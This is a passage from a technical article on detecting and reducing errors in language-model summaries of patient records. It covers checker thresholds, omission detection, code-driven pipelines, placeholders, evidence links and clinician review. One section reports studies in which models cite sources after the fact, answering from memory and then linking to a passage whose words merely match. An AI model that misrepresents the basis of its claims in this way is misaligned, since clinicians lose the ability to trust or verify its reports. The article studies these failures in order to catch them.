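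| Chart summaries | GPT-4 | Comments on 147 summaries | 5 | 46 |
| Clinical trial summaries | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Score from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (none), 51 summaries | Mean 1.55 | Scored separately |

None of these studies tested the latest models or used structured patient data, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would make mistakes with a table of readings.

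The two percentages for consultation notes have different denominators. The 1.47% rate of unsupported sentences is a share of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcripts. Transcripts include greetings and small talk, which makes the omission rate look low. Asgari and colleagues found an average of 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions per note. The 1.47% averages results from prompts of very different quality, and one of the 18 experiments tested notes written by clinicians. The two best prompts produced one and two serious unsupported sentences in 25 notes each. But the researchers compared successive prompts on the same transcripts, so those prompts might do worse on new consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts came from the company's own product.

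In the emergency department study, two trainee doctors compared each summary with the clinician's original note. They called a statement inaccurate if the note contained the correct information and invented if it did not. Both count as unsupported claims here. GPT-4's 100 summaries contained 48 invented and 10 inaccurate statements, or 0.58 per summary, not far from the 0.4 per consultation note.

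Many of these errors reflect how the researchers set up the test. In 15 cases, GPT-4 filled in text that the hospital had removed to protect privacy, which would not happen with a complete record. Another 24 invented details were advice about follow-up care or when to return to hospital, which was often sensible but was not in the note. Excluding both types of error raised the share of error-free summaries from 33% to 47%.

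Kahl and colleagues evaluated a summary tool that Epic built into its record system. Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried it on recent patient records in 2024, before the health system deployed it. They commented on 147 summaries. Of the coded comments, 46 concerned missing information and five concerned invented or wrong information. Nobody checked every sentence against the record, and the comments leave out any errors the physicians failed to notice, so these counts are not error rates.

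Some of the gaps occurred because the tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, including its own output. One physician complained that it had summarised only two notes. Current models can handle far more text. In other cases, the tool left out information from notes it had processed, such as an assessment for a kidney transplant.

The trial benchmark's source material is the closest to structured data, although it includes no individual patient records. It covers 200 trials from the ClinicalTrials.gov registry. For each trial, the models received seven fields, including the number of participants and the results, and wrote summaries for clinicians, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 in total. The prompts required the models to use only the record and to acknowledge missing data.

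One person scored 51 of the summaries, and unsupported claims got the worst average of the six categories, 1.55. That average implies that at least 45% of the summaries received the lowest score and at least 72% had some problem. No second person checked the scores, so these figures could reflect one strict reader.

Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with a small entailment model. Its scores had practically no correlation with the human scores for unsupported claims (−0.06). The model may have given most sentences low scores, supported or not, since the averages were only 0.16 to 0.25 out of 1. Williams suggests instead that a plausible addition can score well because it does not contradict the record, but an entailment model should give a low score to anything the record does not address. Adding published research to the prompts raised the average score by 0.0125, but this is weak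 evidence about unsupported claims if the score does not track them.

### How serious the errors were

Asgari and colleagues found that 44% of the unsupported sentences in their study could have changed diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. They conclude that unsupported content is more likely to cause harm. That is true of a single error, but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were this serious, compared with 84 unsupported sentences.

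In the emergency department study, a senior physician rated the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57. Omissions averaged 0.67 and inventions 0.42, perhaps because so many inventions were routine advice. Three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible. The worst, with a score of 6, attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. GPT-4 had filled a gap left by the privacy software with the invented stroke. The other two errors were omissions, one of which left out the activation of the hospital's emergency stroke procedure.

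An average of 0.57 can therefore hide a few dangerous errors, as can a small number of complaints. In the chart-review study, one of the five comments about wrong information concerned a summary that described a patient's severe aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as moderate. A doctor who believed the summary might delay treatment.

### Deciding which sentences to flag

When a checker scores each sentence, someone still has to choose the score below which a sentence is flagged. Errors get through if that threshold is too low, but if it is too high, clinicians have to review so many correct sentences that the summary saves them little time.

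In *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini judges each summary sentence against the source five times. Each verdict counts as 1 for "supported", 0.5 for "partial" or 0 for "unsupported", and the average is the sentence's support score. For example, "Hyperkalaemia, caused by lisinopril" would score 0.2 if it received three verdicts of "unsupported" and two of "partial". CARE flags every sentence that scores at or below a threshold, which Bedi, Lin and colleagues set using documents with known errors.

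Choosing the threshold takes four steps:

1. Collect calibration documents, in which the unsupported sentences are already labelled.
2. Choose a target α, the highest acceptable share of documents with a missed error.
3. For each possible threshold, count the documents that contain at least one unsupported sentence without a flag. Call this number k.
4. Use the lowest threshold that satisfies the rule below, where n is the number of calibration documents.

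(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 350 calibration documents and a target of 15%, k + 1 can be at most 0.15 × 351 = 52.65, so at most 51 of the documents may contain a missed error. The added 1 counts the next, unseen document as if it had a missed error, which makes the rule slightly conservative.

The researchers tested the method on summaries by Llama-3.3-70B of five kinds of text, none of them structured data. They repeated the split between calibration and test documents 100 times. The last column of the table is an estimate of how many flags were correct:

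share of flags that are real = (share of sentences with errors × share of errors caught) / share of sentences flagged

| Source | Sentences with errors | Sentences flagged | Errors caught | Documents with a missed error | Flags that are real (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation transcripts | 4.4% | 13.7% | 87.5% | 12.2% | 28% |
| Hospital notes (MIMIC) | 6.1% | 13.5% | 85.7% | 12.5% | 39% |
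| Chest X-ray findings | 6.6% | 24.4% | 82.9% | 5.7% | 22% |
| All notes from a hospital stay | 8.5% | 22.6% | 94.9% | 12.8% | 36% |
| Research articles | 4.4% | 7.7% | 86.2% | 6.8% | 49% |

All five missed-error rates were below the 15% target. Without calibration, the default threshold of 0.5 led to missed-error rates above the target in five of seven tests.

Most flags were still false alarms. In 1,000 sentences summarising the MIMIC hospital notes, about 61 would be unsupported. CARE would flag 135 sentences, including 52 of the 61, so it would miss nine errors and raise 83 false alarms. The share of false alarms rises as errors become rarer. If only 1.47% of sentences had errors and the threshold stayed the same, only about one flag in eight would be real. Recalibration could reduce the number of flags.

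A better summariser does not always lead to fewer flags. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini and recalibrated, the checker had to flag 37% to 62% of sentences to meet the same target. They suggest this is because the judge rated more sentences in these summaries as only partially supported. A clinician who sees flags on half the text will probably start to ignore them.

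### What the guarantee covers

The rule guarantees that the average chance of a missed error in a new document is no higher than the target. Summaries without errors count as successes in that average. If two-thirds of summaries contained an error, an overall missed-error rate of 12.5% would mean that the checker missed an error in 19% of the summaries that had one. If fewer than 15% of summaries contained errors, a checker could meet a 15% target without flagging anything.

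The guarantee limits missed errors but not false alarms, so a checker can also meet the target by flagging everything. The small model Qwen3.5-4B did this on both sets of documents where the researchers tried it as the judge. It missed no errors, but its flags could not help clinicians decide which sentences to check.

The 15% target does not apply to individual patients either. A hospital could meet it overall while missing errors in far more than 15% of its longest or most complicated records. The hospital would have to measure the rate for those records separately.

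The mathematics is also valid only if future documents resemble the calibration documents. When the researchers set the threshold on short records of hospital stays and applied it to long ones, the checker missed an error in 17.5% of the summaries. A new summarising model, a new prompt or a different kind of patient could cause a similar problem, so a hospital would need to recalibrate after such changes. A threshold set on hospital notes should not be applied to summaries of home blood pressure readings without new labelled examples.

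The biggest weakness may be that GPT-5, rather than clinicians, produced the labels. Two clinicians checked 46 of the documents. In the consultation notes, GPT-5 identified an average of only 48% of the sentences they considered unsupported. Because GPT-5-mini is a related model, it may miss some of the same errors. It gave a perfect support score to seven of 19 sentences that GPT-5 wrongly accepted in those notes.

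The thresholds worked better than one would expect from those labels. With them, the checker flagged 88% of the sentences that the clinicians considered unsupported (73 of 83), partly because it flagged many doubtful sentences. But the sample was only 46 documents, most of which had also helped to set the thresholds. To test the effect of bad labels, the researchers hid half of the known errors at random during calibration. The share of documents with a missed error then rose to between 17% and 26%. A hospital could avoid depending on GPT-5's labels by having clinicians label the calibration documents, though that would take a lot of their time.

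### Omissions need two thresholds

To find omissions, CARE also scores each source sentence separately for importance and for whether the summary covers it. It then shows the clinician the sentences that look both important and missing.

The two thresholds must be set together. When the researchers calibrated the importance threshold and then added an uncalibrated one for coverage, the checker failed to show 19% to 50% of the omissions in an average document. The coverage threshold had filtered out sentences that the importance threshold was calibrated to show. CARE instead tests pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the pair that shows the whole source. It stops at the first pair for which it cannot establish, with 95% confidence, that the average share of missed omissions is at most 15%. It then uses the passing pair that shows the fewest sentences. This method needs at least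 19 calibration documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is the first power of 0.85 below 0.05.

CARE caught 89% to 92% of the labelled omissions, but it showed 62% to 72% of the sentences in the three longer types of text, compared with 26% in X-ray reports and 29% in consultations. For a full hospital stay, that meant an average of 236 sentences, and a clinician who has to read two-thirds of the record gains little from the summary.

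This guarantee is also weaker than the one for unsupported claims because it limits the average share of omissions missed, not the chance of missing any. At least one omission went undetected in 56% to 94% of the longer documents. Catching nine other omissions would not make up for missing one such as "possible haemolysis".

### Seventy-five reviews

Bedi and colleagues then tested whether the flags helped reviewers. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries of consultations or hospital stays, marked important information that was missing, and edited the text. They saw flags in 37 of the 75 reviews, chosen at random. They covered 79.0% of omissions with flags and 50.4% without, and the reviews took about 11 minutes either way.

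However, the 79.0% includes every omission that CARE displayed, whether or not the clinician acted on it. The flags alone covered 56.7%, and the clinicians found another 22.3% that CARE had not flagged. The share that clinicians themselves marked rose from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The edited summaries showed no clear benefit from the flags. In a GPT-5 check of 70 summaries, editing lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians who could see flags corrected 51% of the flagged unsupported sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so a flag apparently did not make them more likely to fix a sentence.

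The study was too small to settle the question. All three clinicians were co-authors of the paper, and without help they found between 20% and 70% of omissions. They used an earlier version of the flags, so the results may not apply to the version in the table above. Only 17.7% of the omission flags matched GPT-5's labels, compared with 15.2% of the clinicians' own marks. These low figures may be due as much to disagreement about what is important as to mistakes.

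### Learning from what doctors included

*OmitEHR* finds omissions with less computation than CARE, which uses a language model to rate the importance of each sentence and so needs more computation for longer records. OmitEHR learns which sentences matter from summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. It used GPT-5-mini to label whether the doctor's summary reflected each of 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, then trained a small model to predict those labels.

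For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence in the notes by how likely a doctor is to include its content. A language model then checks whether the summary covers the top 100 sentences, and the system reports any that the summary leaves out. Checking one summary takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 US cents, about a sixth of the cost of having a language model score every sentence.

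The review of 250 possible omissions mentioned earlier was half of a comparison between the two approaches. For each of 25 hospital stays, the two clinicians reviewed ten possible omissions from each system, without knowing which system had found them. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250, compared with 83 for the system that used a language model throughout. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of OmitEHR's and 17 of the other system's.

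These figures measure how often the reported omissions were real, but not how many omissions the system missed. Counting those would have required clinicians to read whole records, with about 580 sentences per stay. The list of 100 probably leaves out a lot, because it contained only 52% of the sentences reflected in the doctors' summaries. All the data came from one hospital. Each possible omission came with a short explanation written by a language model, which may have influenced the clinicians. They also saw no sentences that the summary already covered, so the study could not measure how readily they would confirm a false omission.

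A model trained on doctors' summaries also learns doctors' habits. If a repeat potassium test comes back normal, a doctor has little reason to mention the damaged sample in a summary of the whole stay. The model might therefore rank "possible haemolysis" low, even for a patient who has not had the repeat test. The invented patient's record is short enough for ordinary code to check every comment instead of relying on the model's ranking.

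## Limiting what the model writes and linking each sentence to its source

Checkers miss some errors and flag many correct sentences, so it helps if the text has fewer errors to begin with. Developers can reduce errors by having ordinary code do the calculations and apply the rules, so that the model only puts the results into words. They can also add evidence links from sentences to the record entries behind them.

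### Dividing the work between code and model

Cheng and colleagues tested this division of work on their sleep pipeline, in which code chooses the measure to report and the permitted explanations, and one model call writes the text. They ran the test with six language models on 280 nights of data from 20 people.

They compared the pipeline with two designs that did everything in a single model call. The zero-shot design gave the model raw data and written rules. The few-shot design added tables of measurements, worked examples and stricter instructions about numbers. The table shows averages across the six models. Its first column is a share of the numbers in the text, and the other two are shares of outputs.

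| Design | Wrong or unsupported numbers | Wrong measure selected | Unsupported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, then one model call | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| One model call, zero-shot | 24.5% | 80.2% | 11.2% |
| One model call, few-shot | 23.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% |

Moving the analysis into code helped more than using a stronger model. In the pipeline, the small GPT-5 nano got 0.4% of its numbers wrong and cost $0.0005 a night. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 14.9% wrong in the few-shot design and cost almost 40 times as much. The full results show that the pipeline cost slightly more than the few-shot design with every model, although the paper's abstract describes it as cheaper than both alternatives.

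The scoring favours the pipeline because it counts a measure as wrong if Eight Sleep's selection rule would not have picked it, and the pipeline's code follows that rule by definition. A number counts as wrong if it doesn't match the reference facts. In one example, a model wrote that a user had slept 1 hour 38 minutes less than average, when the reference average gave a difference of 1 hour 9 minutes. The study therefore measures how well each design reproduces Eight Sleep's calculations and rules, which is useful to know only if the rules are good.

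### Giving one step back to the model

To find out which steps caused the errors, Cheng and colleagues moved one step at a time from the code to a model. The model returned its result as structured data, and a second call wrote the text. The table again shows averages across the six models.

| Step given to a model | Wrong numbers | Wrong measure selected | Unsupported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
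| None | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Comparing values with baselines | 16.9% | 41.3% | 7.3% |
| Selecting what to report | 1.2% | 65.8% | 8.7% |
| Assigning causes | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Preparing the facts for the writer | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |

Errors in the comparisons also caused errors in the next step, selection. When a model did the comparisons, 41.3% of outputs reported the wrong measure, even though code still did the selecting.

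Stronger models were no safer at assigning causes. Sonnet 4.6 gave an unsupported explanation in 43.6% of outputs and GPT-5 nano in 10.3%. The average of 24.5% probably overstates the effect of this step, because every replacement raised the rate to at least 7%, even when the code still assigned the causes. The few-shot design, in which the model did everything, had a rate of 2.0%. A separate request for causes may encourage a model to find some, as the open prompt did in Zhu and colleagues' study of phone-sensor data.

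The last row concerns the handoff, the packet of facts that the writing model receives. Code had already done the analysis correctly, but errors reappeared when a model prepared the packet. In the normal pipeline, the packet contains the finished comparison in fixed wording, along with tags that the writing model may copy but not add to.

A tag can still mislead by suggesting a cause that the record doesn't establish. For the night shown in the paper, the output placed "Alcohol", "Stress" and "Fever" beside a fall in heart rate variability. A log entry can show that someone drank, but not that drinking caused the fall. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they measured compliance with a policy rather than biological cause. A similar policy for the invented patient might allow "lisinopril" as an explanation for the potassium result because the drug is on the medication list.

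All three researchers worked for Eight Sleep. Nobody rated whether the text was medically sound or useful, and the study included no laboratory results or blood pressure readings. The researchers expect the approach to suit explanations of laboratory results and reports on vital signs, but have not tested it for either use. They also think diagnosis and treatment planning may need a different division of work.

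### Placeholders and fixed formats

Even a model that receives correct facts can miscopy them. One solution is to have the model write placeholders, which code then replaces with values from the record. For the invented patient, the fact list could look like this, with invented dates:

| Placeholder | Text that code inserts |
|---|---|
| {bp_now} | 148/86 mmHg across 22 of 28 expected readings from 18 February to 3 March |
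| {bp_before} | 139/84 mmHg from 4 to 17 February |
| {potassium} | 5.3 mmol/L (range 3.5 to 5.1; laboratory comment "possible haemolysis") |
| {drug} | lisinopril 10 mg daily |

The model might then write:

> Home blood pressure averaged {bp_now}, up from {bp_before}. Potassium was {potassium}. The patient takes {drug}.

The model can't change 148 to 149, because it writes a placeholder instead of the number. It also can't quote the potassium result without the laboratory's comment, because one placeholder contains both.

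*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested placeholders with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly on data unrelated to health. In 20 basketball reports per model, the placeholders pointed to the right field more than 99% of the time. A simpler method that searched the finished text for values found in the data was right only 35% to 46% of the time. Many fields in a basketball table contain the same number, as do many in a medical record, where 86 could be a diastolic pressure or a heart rate.

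The model can also write a formula and leave the calculation to code. On school mathematics problems altered to include very large numbers, GPT-4 got 64% right when it did its own arithmetic and 75% right when code did it. For the invented patient, a model could write the formula for the difference between the two blood pressure averages, and code would do the subtraction.

Placeholders don't control the words around them. "Blood pressure fell from {bp_now} to {bp_before}" contains two correct values but reverses the trend. A model could also write "hyperkalaemia, with potassium at {potassium}" when the potassium is normal. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Code can reject any digit that the model writes outside a placeholder, but trend words and disease names need the checks from earlier sections.

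A fixed output format can rule out some of these words. The developer defines the fields that the model may fill, and a program rejects anything else. If the trend field accepts only "up", "down" or "unchanged", the model can't write "sharply" there, and code can compare the chosen word with the data. If the format has no fields for causes or advice, it doesn't prompt the model to supply them.

Text in the right format can still be wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' few-shot design, every output from all six models had a valid format, but almost a quarter of the numbers were wrong. A free-text field can contain any error that ordinary prose can. In one output from the sleep pipeline, the model used the field for suggested improvements to recommend ten minutes of muscle relaxation.

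### When a draft fails a check

A program that rejects a draft can tell the model what was wrong and ask for another. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes this method in a system that answered patients' questions from hospital notes. If the model cited a sentence that did not exist, the program reported the mistake and tried again, up to five times.

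Regeneration works only as well as the check. Suppose that 30% of drafts contain an error, and that the checker rejects 70% of those but also 10% of the correct ones. Of 100 drafts, it would accept 63 correct and 9 faulty ones, so the share of accepted drafts with an error would be

9 / (63 + 9) = 12.5%

That is much better than 30%, but more attempts would not improve it, because every draft goes through the same imperfect check. The calculation also assumes that the drafts are independent. In practice, a model that reads "hypertension" into the blood pressure data may do so in every draft, until one implies the disease without naming it and passes the check.

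The program also needs a fallback for when every attempt fails. At the rates above, the checker would reject 28% of drafts, so three attempts in a row would fail about 2% of the time (0.28³). Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' program replaced a text it could not process with "The text is not available". For clinical data, a better fallback is a plain template that prints each item on the fact list as a stock sentence. These sentences read stiffly, but they include the potassium comment and the number of readings.

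Instead of starting again, a model can revise only the doubtful sentences. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, describe a system that does this with clinical notes and consultations, without any extra training:

1. One component selects the sentences of the source that seem most important.
2. A model drafts a summary from them.
3. A detector flags sentences that the full source does not support, or that seem to rely too little on it.
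4. A model rewrites the flagged sentences, using only the source sentences selected at the start.
5. A supervisor component decides whether to repeat the check or stop.

To estimate how far a sentence relies on the source, the detector uses attention weights, internal numbers that reflect how much the model draws on each earlier word. The score for each word of the summary is

attention to the source / (attention to the source + attention to the summary so far)

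By this formula, the first word of any summary scores 1 because no summary text precedes it. The score therefore depends on where a sentence appears as well as how well the source supports it.

Two other details could let errors through. The loop stops when a check flags nothing new, so it can end with an unsupported sentence still in the summary if the last revision left that sentence unchanged. The fourth step can't restore a comment such as "possible haemolysis" if the first step left it out. It is unclear how well the first step works, because the printed formula averages each word's total attention, which is always 1, and so gives every sentence the same importance score. The software may use a different formula.

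Twenty-three people compared AgenticSum's revisions with ordinary drafts for three clinical notes. On a scale from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe), they rated the drafts between 3.7 and 4.1 and the revisions between 1.9 and 2.1. Most of the raters did not have medical degrees, and three notes are too few to show how the system performs in general use. Piya and Beheshti say subtle omissions remain a problem.

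### Training against detected errors

Revising every summary makes each one slower and more expensive to produce. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses revision to produce training data. A detector flagged unsupported content in a draft, and the model revised the draft. The researchers then trained the model on pairs of drafts and revisions, which no clinician had to label, to make the revised version more likely and the first draft less likely.

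They tested the method by having models write discharge instructions from hospital notes. Clinicians counted the errors without knowing which model had written each text. The table shows the counts for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Method | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with the better detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
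| Training on clinicians' own texts | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Training on pairs of drafts and revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Asking the model to revise its own work without a detector fixed most of the contradictions but added new unsupported claims. Training on texts written by clinicians made the results much worse. Hegselmann and colleagues found that clinicians often include things they know from outside the notes. A model trained on clinicians' texts may therefore learn to add facts that its source does not contain.

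Training on pairs gave the best total but left the number of contradictions at 8, whereas revision with the same detector had reduced it to 1. This matters less for structured data, because code can catch most contradicted numbers. Training on pairs is more useful for reducing invented conditions and procedures, which fell from 10 to 4.

These small counts come from one task and aren't adjusted for text length, so a method that produced shorter texts would look better. The gain also depends on the model. The small Gemma-3 4B made only 15 errors before training and 13 after. A model trained this way also learns the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags "possible haemolysis", training teaches the model to omit it.

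### Three ways to make a link

A reader may want to check the text against the record, no matter what wrote it. Evidence links make this easier, and a program can create them at different points.

| When the program chooses the evidence | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| After writing: it searches for entries that match each finished sentence | Works with any model | May find an entry that is merely similar |
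| During writing: the model names an entry beside each claim | The link comes with the text | The model may name the wrong entry or none |
| Before writing: it selects entries, and the model sees only those | Limits what the model can use | Anything left out of the selection can't appear |

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared linking during writing with adding or checking links afterwards, using four sets of general text. Links added or checked afterwards covered more of the text and were about as accurate. Linking during writing favoured accuracy over coverage and took longer. The quality of the search for evidence mattered most with either method. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes writing text and links together as more efficient, but compares it with methods that analyse the model's internal signals after writing, so the two papers don't necessarily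 conflict.

Finding the source of a sentence after the summary is written is harder when the two use different words. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) reports a large difference in wording between hospital notes and discharge summaries, so it treats word-overlap scores as only a rough guide. It relies mainly on people reviewing links to the source text.

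The best evidence on linking clinical text to its source comes from the ArchEHR-QA competitions, which use notes rather than structured data. In 2025, systems answered patients' questions about their hospital care and cited numbered sentences from the notes. Of the 24 teams that described their systems, 20 selected the evidence before writing answers, and five added a separate step to assign citations.

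The organisers compared the cited sentences with those that annotators had marked as essential. The best system had an F1 of 58.8%. On average, 6.6 of a note's 26 sentences were essential, so a system that cited every sentence would have scored about 40%:

F1 = 2 × (0.254 × 1) / (0.254 + 1) = 0.405

With a simple prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 43.7%, and five of the 24 teams did worse. About two-thirds of the sentences it cited were essential, but it found only a third of the essential sentences.

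CL4Health's *ArchEHR-QA 2026* set separate tasks for finding the evidence and matching it to a finished answer. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) used models that run on a single notebook computer to find the evidence. Most of its methods were little better than citing every sentence, and its best score in the final test was 51.6%. Stronger models may do better, but a hospital that wants to keep patient data on small local machines should not assume the links will be good.

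Linking a sentence to its source is easier with structured data, because the code that calculates a fact can store the identifiers of the entries it used. The fact's placeholder then links the sentence to those entries without a search.

### A linked summary of the invented patient

Here is a summary with links for the invented patient. The identifiers and times are also invented.

| Sentence | Evidence | Time |
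|---|---|---|
| Home blood pressure averaged 148/86 mmHg across 22 of 28 expected readings. | Entries BP-41 to BP-62, and the calculation | 18 February, 07:10, to 3 March 2026, 19:05 |
| The average over the previous 14 days was 139/84 mmHg. | Stored average AVG-02 | 4 to 17 February 2026 |
| Potassium was 5.3 mmol/L, above the range of 3.5 to 5.1, but the laboratory noted possible haemolysis. | Entry LAB-118: value, range and comment | Sample taken 3 March 2026, 08:40 |
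| The patient takes lisinopril 10 mg daily. | Entry MED-07 | Last updated 12 January 2026 |
| The problem list does not mention hypertension. | Search of the problem list, no match | Searched 4 March 2026, 09:15 |

The times also let a doctor see that nobody has updated the lisinopril entry for seven weeks and ask whether the patient still takes it.

Kazemzadeh and colleagues propose links of this kind as a future addition to EHRSummarizer. Their design collects the data into a "context package", which groups entries by topic, keeps their times and removes repetition. Summary sentences would link to items in the package. If the package merged three orders for lisinopril into one item, the link would also need to lead to the original orders so that a doctor could tell which was current. They have not measured how well the design works, and a company involved in developing the technology funded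 the paper.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues timed 60 people, recruited online, as they decided whether basketball reports matched a table of statistics. Some reports contained a planted error, in which a number came from the wrong field and differed from the correct one by no more than 2. Half of the reports had links that showed each number's source when the reader pointed at the number.

People took 20% less time with links but were no better at finding errors. They also felt 5% more confident in their answers, which would be a problem in a clinic if their accuracy did not also improve. They may have missed some errors because a link to the wrong field still shows the same number as the text, so the reader has to notice that the field's name is wrong. A link for a blood pressure reading should therefore display the name of the test and the date as well as the value. Busy clinicians may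 not open such links at all.

### Does the entry exist, and does it support the sentence?

Code can easily check that a linked entry exists. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues had 16 AI systems investigate 750 cases from real hospital records, which included structured data and notes. One question was whether a patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a CT scan. Between 98.5% and 100% of the record identifiers in the systems' reports matched data that the system had retrieved. Invented identifiers were so rare that this check barely separates good systems from bad ones.

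A citation can point to a real entry that is irrelevant to the claim. Chatrath and colleagues therefore split each report into atomic claims and used an LLM judge to decide whether the cited evidence supported each one. The evidence had to come from the right patient, hospital stay and time. A claim with no usable citation also failed.

A sample answer published with the 2025 ArchEHR-QA task shows why this second check is necessary. A patient had asked whether medication could have cleared the sludge in his bile duct without a procedure called ERCP. The answer was that medication alone "may not effectively clear" the blockage, and it linked to the first sentence of the note. That sentence describes stents placed during the ERCP and mentions stones and sludge, but has nothing about whether medication works.

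The competition's scoring would still count this link as correct, because annotators had marked the first sentence as essential to the question. The score measures whether a system cites the right sentences overall, not whether each one supports the claim beside it. To find out whether its links are trustworthy, a hospital has to check each claim against the evidence cited for it, using the methods described earlier.

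### Did the model use the entry?

A link can point to an entry that supports the sentence but had no influence on it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and helped to produce it. A model may answer from memory and then look for a source that matches. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations showed this behaviour. Links added by a separate search after writing cannot show which entries the model used.

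Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with general-knowledge questions and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B:

1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one after each sentence.
2. A program copied four words from the answer onto the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence.
3. The model answered again, and the program checked whether the citation had moved to the altered passage.

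In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the program added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a description of a Batman television episode, the model cited the altered description instead, although the original article was still available.

To isolate the effect of the added words, Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate at which the model cited the same passage without them:

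effect = P(cites passage | words added) − P(cites passage | no words added)

Subtracting the citation rate without the added words matters because a high rate can look alarming even when the added words didn't raise it. In one version of the test, the program added words to passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited those passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with the added words, compared with 100% without them.

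In the main version, the citation moved for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13%) on questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on questions based on other web pages. Three models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. When a citation moves, it shows that a passage can get the link because its words match, but it doesn't show which passage shaped the answer.

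For a patient summary, whether the entry supports the sentence matters more than whether the model used that entry to write it. A doctor who opens the potassium entry and finds 5.3 can rely on that number even if the model took it from somewhere else in the prompt. But the experiment suggests a practical risk. A medical record may contain dozens of potassium results in almost identical words, and a model that links by matching words could easily pick one from the wrong month. With placeholders, code takes the value from a named entry, so the link shows where that value came from, but it doesn't guarantee where the words around it came from.

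### What links cannot show

A rewrite can link every sentence to the correct source and still leave out "possible haemolysis". Link accuracy and completeness therefore need separate measures. Chatrath and colleagues also scored how many required findings each report covered, using clinician-checked lists for each type of case.

Developers can use the links to find some omissions by listing the parts of the record that no sentence cites. This works only if each link points to a particular field. If the rewrite gives only the potassium value but links to the whole entry, the laboratory's comment in that entry will seem to be covered. For a long hospital record, the list would be too long to read unless it were ranked.

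A statement that information is missing, such as "the problem list doesn't mention hypertension", has no entry to link to, so it has to link to the search and its result. Chatrath and colleagues accept a correctly targeted search that finds nothing as part of an investigation, because the lack of data may be central to the case. However, an empty result only supports saying that the information wasn't found. In one of their cases, seven of the 16 systems stated that a patient did not have an infection of the abdominal fluid, although the record contained no test of that fluid.

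Links also work poorly for conclusions that rest on many entries. A doctor can't confirm an average of 148/86 by opening one reading, and few would open all 22. The link should lead to the calculation and show the readings, their total and the number of missing ones on one screen. Some scoring rules also penalize such links. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark for medical summaries, credits a cited sentence only if it supports the summary by itself. Neither blood pressure average would count under that rule as evidence for "blood pressure rose", which depends on both.

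A model might write "Hypertension is worsening despite lisinopril" and link the sentence to the two blood pressure averages and the medication list. A doctor who opens these entries will find real, relevant data and may feel reassured, although no entry contains the diagnosis or the reason for the prescription. Linking each claim separately would show that the entries support "blood pressure rose" and "takes lisinopril" but not "hypertension" or "despite".

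## Clinician review, and what happens when rewritten text enters the record

Most of these systems rely on a clinician to correct the text before anyone acts on it. Pakull and colleagues point out that this assumes expert reviewers will find every critical error before the patient receives the text. They warn that reviewers tend to trust AI-written text too much and do worse under the pressure of real work.

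Clinician review adds protection by catching errors that earlier checks missed. Suppose a checker misses 10% of unsupported claims and a clinician misses 40%. If their misses are independent, 4% get past both. If the clinician misses every claim the checker missed, 10% get through, the same as without the review.

### Why reviewers accept wrong text

The FDA warns about automation bias, which is over-reliance on automated output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this bias also leads people to discount contradictory information. They may overlook signs of an error or assume that the system's judgement is better than their own.

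*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The effect in practice could be much smaller, because real systems make far fewer errors and no patient depended on these readings.

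Fluent, confident wording may make the bias worse. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. Small changes would be hard to see in any case. "Home readings averaged 149/86" reads as well as "Home readings averaged 148/86", so a reviewer has to remember the right value or open the record to catch the change.

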